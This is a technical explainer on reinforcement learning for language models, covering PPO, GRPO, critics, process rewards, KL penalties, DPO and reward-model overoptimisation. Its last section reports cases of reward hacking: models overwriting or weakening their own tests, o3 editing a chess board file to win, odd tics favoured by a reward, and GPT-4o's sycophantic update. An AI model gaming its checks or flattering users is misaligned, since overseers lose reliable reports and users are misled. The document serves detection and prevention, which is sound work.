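The choice of λ matters more in long answers, because the final reward reaches a token k steps earlier with a weight of λ^k. At λ = 0.95, a common choice in older work, that weight is 0.6% after 100 tokens and practically zero after 1,000. In *LE CRITIQUE* (2026), Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison tried λ = 0.999888, which gives the final reward a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token answer. This clearly improved training on a set of reasoning puzzles compared with λ = 1. They note that DeepSeek's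 report on R1 compared only 0.95 and 1, so some of the evidence against critics may come from poor settings of λ.

### PPO's clipped update

Advantages show which tokens should become more likely, but not how far to go. The attempts come from the policy as it was before the update, so the estimates become less reliable as the policy moves away from it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, the method OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, to limit each update. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For each token, PPO maximises

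min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces a ρ outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.2.

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 10% and has an advantage of +0.5. Raising the probability to 12% raises the objective from 0.5 to 0.6, but raising it further doesn't increase the objective. If the advantage were negative, the incentive to lower the probability would end at 8%.

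Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way. If the probability of the good token has dropped to 7%, the clipped term is constant at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it provides no gradient to raise the probability again. The unclipped term is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The minimum selects this smaller term, whose gradient still pushes the probability up.

Updates aimed at other tokens can still push this token past 12% despite the clip, because all tokens share the same network weights. The clip also doesn't stop the model from drifting far over many updates, so developers often limit that drift with a separate KL penalty.

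### GRPO: doing without a critic

A critic is often as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory and has to be trained alongside it. In 2024 DeepSeek published a method without one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares attempts at the same prompt, as described in the previous section, and each attempt's advantage is

A = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

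If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so every token in a successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, and every token in a failed one about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes larger advantages. A single success in eight attempts gets about +2.65, while four successes in eight get +1 each. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, so the advantages in the first example are +0.75 and −0.25.

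A failed attempt may begin with nine correct steps before going wrong in the tenth, and GRPO discourages all ten. It can still work because such errors average out. In the earlier example, the model gets a maths question right half the time, but one opening line raises its chances to 90%. Attempts with that line earn 0.9 on average, so without the division their average advantage is about 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is the line's true advantage. (It is slightly smaller in practice because each attempt's own reward is part of the group's average.) GRPO therefore behaves much like PPO at λ = 1 with a critic that gives the same value at every token, and its advantage estimates have little bias but a lot of noise.

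In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues argue that training without a critic still carries information about value. A language model computes each token using internal states from earlier positions, so the gradient from a later token also adjusts the computations at those positions. In an idealised model with continuous actions, this backward signal equals, on average, the slope of the value function. Real tokens are discrete, so the match is only approximate, and the bound on the error is looser where the model is unsure of its next token. The argument helps explain why GRPO works on long answers, but it doesn't show that GRPO assigns credit as well as a good critic would.

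### Scoring each step

Developers can grade each step directly instead of inferring credit from the final grade. An *outcome reward model* scores a finished solution, and a *process reward model* scores each step of it. In the best-known early test, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled the steps of 75,000 solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. They stopped at the first mistake in each solution and produced about 800,000 labels.

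A process reward model built from GPT-4 learned to predict these labels. The researchers multiplied the steps' probabilities of being correct to get a solution's score, the probability that every step was correct. Ten steps at 95% each, for example, give a score of 0.60. When the model picked the best of many solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

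The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical ones, and step labels still gave better results. The experiment shows that step labels produce a better reward model for selecting among solutions. It doesn't show whether they produce a better training reward, because the researchers never used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their headline score is also out of date. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), Shan, Zhong and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 87.2% on MATH500, a similar test, without any selection among its answers.

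Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later researchers automated it. A model might finish the solution 20 times from the end of a step, and if 14 of the continuations are right, the step scores 0.7. This score estimates the step's action value, which is the expected final reward if that particular model continues from there. A correct step can therefore score low if it leads to algebra that the model can't handle, and a wrong one can score high if the model usually notices and fixes the mistake.

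*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows that using such a value as a reward can favor steps that make no progress. Suppose a strong model can solve a problem 90% of the time from any sensible starting point. A step that merely restates the question then scores 0.9, and so does the next restatement. Setlur and colleagues trained a policy on values from a strong model, and it kept rephrasing the question and never solved it.

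Their remedy is to reward progress, meaning the change in the chance of success from before a step to after it. A step that only restates the question then gets no reward. This change is called the step's advantage, and the model whose chance of success is measured is called the *prover*. If the prover is the policy itself, the reward adds nothing to standard training, which already uses the policy's own advantages. Very strong and very weak provers don't help separate good steps from bad, because they succeed or fail almost regardless of the step.

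One useful prover is the policy with several tries. If the policy succeeds with probability p on each try, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3. With four tries, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the step's effect is easier to detect than with one try. With 32 tries, the chance rises only from 0.97 to nearly 1. When Setlur and colleagues used these scores to guide a search for solutions, four tries worked best.

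If each step also received credit for later progress, the changes in value would add up to the final reward minus a constant, as with potentials, and the bonus would not change which policy is best. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress, on top of the usual credit for the final answer. This makes the bonus effective, but it also lets a prover with different strengths pull the policy towards steps that suit the prover. Their theory therefore requires that the prover and the policy not differ too much in which steps help them.

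For Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, training with progress rewards gave over 6% higher accuracy than training with an outcome reward model, and matched its accuracy with about a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier automated process rewards had gained only 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, even though they soon outperformed it.

Process reward models are also learned, so they make errors. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that policies trained directly on their scores exploit those errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the learned scorer with a program that checks whether each step's output has the declared type. A policy can't easily get the wrong type past this check, but a step that is declared to return a number can still return an incorrect one.

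### When a critic is worth its cost

Most open developers dropped critics after DeepSeek-R1, citing critics' memory use, complexity and unreliable estimates. In 2026 several groups reexamined that choice. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. It varies the *batch size*, the number of attempts used for each update, and compares PPO-style advantages with GRPO's while keeping the rest of the update rule the same.

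Their explanation starts from the direction in which an update moves the model. If B is the batch size, the expected agreement with the ideal direction is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where 1 would be perfect. Here ν measures the noise, which larger batches average out, and c is the agreement that remains once the noise is gone. A critic tends to lower the noise, but its own errors can lower c. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 attempts per update, the agreement is 0.50 with the critic and 0.25 without it. With 4,096 attempts, it is 0.79 with the critic and 0.90 without. The two are equal at a batch size of 1,500.

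The language model results follow this pattern:

| Task | Smaller batches | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers of up to 4,096 tokens | 4 and 16 attempts: best PPO version ahead by 1.9–2.7 points | 1,024 and 4,096 attempts: GRPO ahead or tied |
| Command-line tasks, up to 64 turns | 128 and 512 attempts: PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points | 2,048 attempts: tied within 0.6 points |

Longer tasks spread one reward over more actions, which raises the noise and favours methods that use a critic. In a simulated pendulum task with 5-step attempts, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic, but with 200-step attempts it needed 65,536. PPO versions that relied less on the critic performed better at large batch sizes because the critic's errors affected them less.

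On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the GPU-hours (91 against 342), including those spent on the critic. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. A developer with expensive attempts and a small budget therefore has the most to gain from a critic. However, the command-line figures come from a single training run per setting, and all the critics received extra information, such as a reference solution or the task's hidden tests, so a critic without it might do worse.

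### Critics with more information or more time

Venkatraman and colleagues explain why showing a critic a reference solution doesn't distort the goal. At λ = 1, the critic's value is only a baseline subtracted from the final reward. If that baseline doesn't depend on which token the model picks next, it changes the advantage of every possible token by the same amount, so on average it doesn't favour any of them. A reference solution meets this condition, but the attempt's own grade doesn't, because it depends on the tokens the model picks. A critic that saw the grade could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

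In their experiments with 4-billion-parameter models, critics with extra information gave better results than ordinary critics and GRPO-style averages in every setting tested. The gain over an ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where the critic otherwise has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a partly filled grid can still be completed correctly. Tasks without a reference solution can benefit too. On a programming task, the extra information was the other three attempts at the same problem and their rewards.

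Venkatraman and colleagues also tested TETHER, whose baseline is a weighted average of the critic's value and the average reward of the other attempts in the group. The weight on the critic starts at zero and rises as the critic proves better at predicting rewards. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks but did worse than the plain group average on Sudoku, so adding a critic this way can still hurt performance.

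Shan and colleagues instead had the critic write an analysis of the partial solution before rating its chance of success from 0 to 10. They found that ordinary critics hardly improved as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and that results varied a lot between repeated runs. One reason may be that an ordinary critic has to produce its value in a single pass through the network, which theory suggests is too little computation for some value functions. Their critic's errors were smaller at every size and shrank as the model grew. It picked the better of two possible next steps 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary critic.

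The resulting policy averaged 51.9% on six maths tests, against 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. The method used about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO, which is a lot for such a small gain, although the lead was still growing when training ended.

The experiment also shows how a critic differs from a judge. A critic estimates the chance that a half-finished answer will end well, which depends on the model finishing it, whereas a judge can assess whether an answer is right without knowing which model wrote it. Strong general models often make good judges, but GPT-5 was a poor critic of the 8-billion-parameter policy. Its mean squared error was 0.129 even when the prompt described the policy's size and average success rate, compared with 0.051 for a trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

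### Using a critic as the only reward

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested using a value estimate as the reward. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic on maths problems with an ordinary answer checker, which graded about 563,000 attempts. They then froze the critic and continued training the model with the critic's value at the last token as the only reward. Once an answer is complete, no tokens remain to be generated, so a perfect critic's value would equal the checker's grade.

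The real critic scored a right answer above a wrong one about 96% of the time. But among answers to the same problem that were equally right or wrong, it gave longer ones lower scores. A critic with this flaw makes updates noisier when used as a baseline at λ = 1, but it doesn't change the training goal. If its value is used as the reward, however, the policy is also rewarded for shorter answers. When Li and colleagues used the raw value this way, the policy largely stopped reasoning, and its answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps.

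To prevent this, they corrected the scores for length and converted them to pass or fail, so that the policy gained nothing by pushing a passing score higher. Training on the corrected score without the pass mark did better for a while, reaching 29.2% on the AIME 2026 maths competition compared with a peak of 25.0% for PPO with the answer checker, but then dropped below it.

Training was stable with the pass mark. After 300 steps, the model averaged 41.1% on four tests, against 41.8% for PPO with the answer checker. Li and colleagues describe this as matching supervised training, but the starting model already scored 40.0%. Training with the checker had therefore added less than two points, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a large difference. The method also still depends on labels, because the critic had learned from the graded attempts. The frozen reward gradually became too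 lenient. Its pass rate was at most 1 percentage point above the checker's at first, but about 5 points above it by step 300.

A critic can also score unfinished attempts, which an answer checker can't do, and its value is then a forecast. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the attempts were cut off, yet the policy trained with the critic did slightly better than one trained with the checker under the same limit (47.6% against 46.6% on average during training) and used 19% fewer GPU-hours. Forecasts made too early are much less useful. In a run with a limit of 1,024 tokens and the raw value as the reward, fewer than 1% of attempts at the start of training finished. The share of training problems solved within the limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy on test problems, where the model had more tokens to reason with, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

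## Limiting how hard the model is optimised against the reward

The experiment with the critic showed that a frozen reward becomes less reliable as training goes on. A reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them. Eventually the measured reward may keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Developers can limit how far the policy moves, stop training early, or improve the reward during training.

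### A price on distance

The usual limit is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and β is the price of distance. For one prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The penalty is zero when the policy matches the reference policy, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference rarely gives. It also helps keep the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

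The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective for one prompt into

−β Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, and let

π∗(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π∗). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π = π∗. This policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

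Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively. Each answer's weight is its reference probability times e^(reward/β). At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the second answer's share rises from 10% to 0.74/1.64, or about 45%.

| β | Share of the second answer | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
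| Before training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a β that suits one reward model may be far too weak or too strong for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an answer the reference model never gives has zero probability under the best policy, whatever its reward.

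The formula gives the same result whether or not an answer deserves its reward, so if the second answer is wrong but fools the grader, its share still rises to 99.96% at β = 0.1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training with imperfect checkers, concludes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty guarantees that hacking stays rare only if the reference rarely hacks and the policy stays close to it.

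### Training on comparisons directly

The same formula leads to a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels. Putting the model being trained in place of π∗ gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l the one they rejected:

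L = −ln σ( β ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the reward model's loss with β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the score, so each update changes the answers' probabilities instead of their scores. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

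β determines how far the policy must move from the reference to fit a given preference. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the reward gap is 0.99. The fitted policy's odds of writing A rather than B are then 7.3 times the reference's odds at β = 0.5, and about 21,000 times at β = 0.1.

Lambert notes that β fixes this trade-off in advance, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that the resulting limit holds only at the exact solution and doesn't restrain the policy before training gets there. When each pair of answers has a single vote, widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers always lowers the loss, so there may be no finite solution. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Song and colleagues that such methods need data covering whatever any policy might write, while reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the best policy writes.

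### The value function inside the policy

At β = 0.5, the two-answer example has Z = 1.64, so β ln Z is 0.247. This is the prompt's value after the penalty, which is the average reward of 0.451 minus 0.5 × 0.408 for distance from the reference. For the second answer, β ln(0.451/0.1) is 0.753, which equals its reward of 1 minus 0.247. The same calculation gives −0.247 for the first answer. So β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference is an advantage, meaning the answer's reward minus the prompt's value.

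Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that this also holds token by token:

β ln( π∗(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V∗(s′) − V∗(s)

This is a Bellman equation in which V∗ counts future penalties as well as future rewards. A policy trained only on whole answers therefore implies a judgement about each token. To illustrate this, the researchers altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and calling the entry-level job a management position. Both errors stood out in the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model. A handful of examples like this doesn't measure how well DPO assigns credit.

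If log-ratios are advantages, searching for the most probable answer under a DPO policy amounts to searching for the highest implied reward. Keeping five partial answers at each step of the search raised win rates by 10–15%. Keeping more made the answers much longer and lowered the win rate, so search alone can overoptimise a policy.

*VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar identity to replace the critic in reinforcement learning. Its value is the expected reward without the penalty, so it also subtracts β times the KL divergence at each token. The result is the token's advantage, and over a whole answer these advantages should add up to the final reward minus the prompt's average reward. In the example, 0.753 − 0.204 = 0.549, which is the reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.451. One part of the loss trains the policy to make the advantages add up this way, and another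 uses them in a PPO-style update.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 39.5% on four maths tests, against 37.4% with GRPO. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, the lead grew from 2.1 to 3.7 points (35.9% against 32.2%). They ran each setting once and didn't compare the method with a well-tuned critic, so it isn't clear whether the implied values are as good as learned ones.

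### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers studying overoptimisation need a measure of true quality that is practical to use thousands of times. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

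They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n selection, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be fitted constants (the paper calls them α and β, but b is unrelated to the penalty). The gain in gold score was close to

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

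The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), at a height of a²/(4b), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

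For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen so that the peak falls at 4 nats.

| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, best-of-16 gets 90% of the possible gain with about a ninth of the answers needed to reach the peak. So a developer who doesn't know where the peak is loses little by stopping well before it.

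One of the paper's samples illustrates the decline, using the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge but the gold model scored far lower. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. So even the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. The experiment also leaves out errors in the human labels.

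Larger proxies led to higher peaks, with the coefficients a and b changing smoothly as the number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, a stayed the same and only b fell. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

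A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. If this holds more widely, a developer could find a stopping point with a small policy and use it for a large one, though two sizes are limited evidence.

KL distances aren't comparable between methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

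Random errors alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score. The researchers think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike the proxy's training data, such as much longer ones.

Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO, although DPO has no separate proxy reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO-type methods, as judged by GPT-4. Adding a correction for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

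### How far a given amount of data reaches

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of those answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the gain over the starting policy is at most about

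σ √( 2 min(K, ln(pM)) )

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so the comparisons can't support a larger gain than that. K should therefore grow with ln(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

If 1% of answers suit a given prompt, 30,000 comparisons support about 5.7 nats and 300,000 support about 8.0. Ten times the data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 18%. Since nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, the rule gives how K should change with more data, but not its value.

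To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. √(ln M) had a clearer lead over ln M for the larger proxies, but the slow growth is still better established than the exact formula. The researchers simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting stored answers instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in real training runs.

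### When a penalty fails completely

A KL penalty relies on the model having to move far from the reference model to reach extreme rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

Suppose the reference policy writes an answer whose reward is too high by at least t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way except that this probability is 1/t^0.8.

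| Size of the error, t | How often the new policy exploits it | Added reward, at least | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 16 | 0.0005 |

The reward rises while the divergence falls towards zero, so no value of β rules this policy out. But the policy is hardly more useful than the reference, because the two behave the same way almost all the time.

By contrast, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without bound. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. A search for extreme scores found a token sequence so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But independence probably fails in practice. If a reward model favours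 longer answers, padding makes an answer both overrated and worse, which may be why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

An upper limit on the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, because no error can be huge. It doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation, which occurs in the two-answer example even though the reward never exceeds 1. Limiting the reward can also distort the goal. For example, if a trading program's reward stops falling once a loss is large, the program is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

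### Choosing a limit

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, halting the policy's drift sooner. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result from training an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that gave scores without reasoning first. None of the four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, prevented reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge. A penalty can still keep training stable. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), a stronger penalty helped stop a model's written reasoning from shrinking away on tasks whose answers can't be checked.

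Early stopping is simpler because it needs no reference model during training. But the reward is still rising when quality peaks, so developers need a separate measure to know when to stop, as they would in a short test run. If they check too many saved versions of the policy against the same small set of expert ratings, they start to favour versions that benefit from errors in those ratings as well as errors in the reward.

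An *ensemble* makes the reward itself harder to exploit. The developer trains several reward models and combines their scores, for example by taking the lowest. If three models score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the reward is 0.1, so the policy gains little from an answer that exploits errors in only two of them. This doesn't help when all the models share an error, which is likely if they learned from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

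Fresh labels deal with the cause more directly. The developer pauses training, has people compare the policy's current answers, and fits a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit by splitting a distance d into k equal rounds. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

At the peak of a single run, the gain is b × d. Four rounds covering the same total distance would multiply that gain by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. Still, it suggests that a developer should save part of a fixed labelling budget for answers the policy produces later. Christiano and colleagues' Pong result supports this, since their player learned badly when all the judgements came at the start.

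### Why runs with verifiable rewards drop the penalty

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system based on GRPO, has no KL penalty in its objective. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long solutions, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follow DAPO in omitting it. Kang and colleagues call this common practice and also turned the penalty off in their GRPO runs.

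The main argument for a penalty is that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from its training data. This doesn't apply to a program that compares a final answer with the known one, because the program has no training data. The penalty can also limit how much the policy improves. If the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, then at β = 0.2 the best policy under the penalty solves it only 1.5% of the time, however long training lasts. Kang and colleagues suggest that a fixed reference is useful early on but may hold the model back later, when further progress requires moving beyond it. Dropping the penalty also saves the computation of running the reference model on every answer.

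Developers who drop the penalty usually keep PPO's clip on each update. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), DAPO loosens the clip by raising the upper limit on a token's probability ratio from the usual 1.2 to 1.28. The clip doesn't limit drift over many updates, so a policy that starts to exploit a gap in the tests can keep shifting towards that behaviour.

A model trained without a penalty may also lose variety and settle on one way of solving each problem. The standard penalty protects only weakly against this, because it adds little when the model abandons an answer. In the two-answer example, raising the second answer's probability from 10% to 99.96% gives a penalty of 2.30 nats, and abandoning the first answer entirely would give almost exactly the same penalty. In the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the penalty for the same move is 6.70 nats, and it would be infinite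 if the model abandoned the first answer entirely. *The Choice of Divergence* therefore proposes penalties that include this opposite direction, so that the model can become more accurate without losing the other solutions it could already produce.

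## Finding and repairing reward hacking during training

Reward rises both when a policy gets better at its task and when it exploits a gap in its grader, so developers have to look beyond the reward curve to find reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how hacking escalates as models become more capable. A model first exaggerates surface features such as length, then takes shortcuts in its reasoning, then exploits the judge's biases, and finally tampers with tests or tools. This order is only a tendency, since in *Steering RL Training* a model with just 4 billion parameters learned to overwrite the function that tested its code within about 100 steps in every observed run.

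### The signs

The first sign of reward hacking is usually that the reward keeps rising while a separate measure of quality stalls or falls. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a game in which it must combine a few numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, for example, it could answer 2 × 3 + 7. The model also writes the function that tests its solution, and it earns the full reward if the solution passes. It can therefore write a test that accepts any solution, and by the end of training it did so on most attempts. The researchers also tested the model on a version of the game where this trick is impossible. Training collapsed in two of three runs, and average success on that version fell far below its starting level.

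Odd phrases that keep recurring are another sign of reward hacking. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread to responses outside the personality, probably partly because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training data.

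A verbal tic, such as mentioning goblins, is easier to trace than most traits because it is easy to count and few reward signals could have caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

Success on a task that nobody could complete honestly is strong evidence of reward hacking. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine it cannot beat. The model never won a normal game, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. Palisade tested a finished model, but developers can run similar tests on saved versions of a model during training.

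Developers should keep impossible tasks out of the reward, though. If one of eight attempts at an impossible task passes by cheating, GRPO strongly reinforces the cheat and discourages the seven honest failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that tasks that are impossible without cheating, and tasks that are easy to cheat on, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) gets similarly clear evidence of cheating from ordinary tasks by planting loopholes in them and automatically detecting when a model uses one.

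Finally, a model may start writing notes to its grader. Such notes make sense when the prompt mentions a reviewer, but if the model writes them when nobody has mentioned one, it has probably learned something about being graded that it now applies to every task.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains what the company thought had gone wrong.

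OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers.

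Testing changes to the reward one at a time can miss failures that appear only when the changes are combined. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the total by 0.3 towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.1, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so training will favour it.

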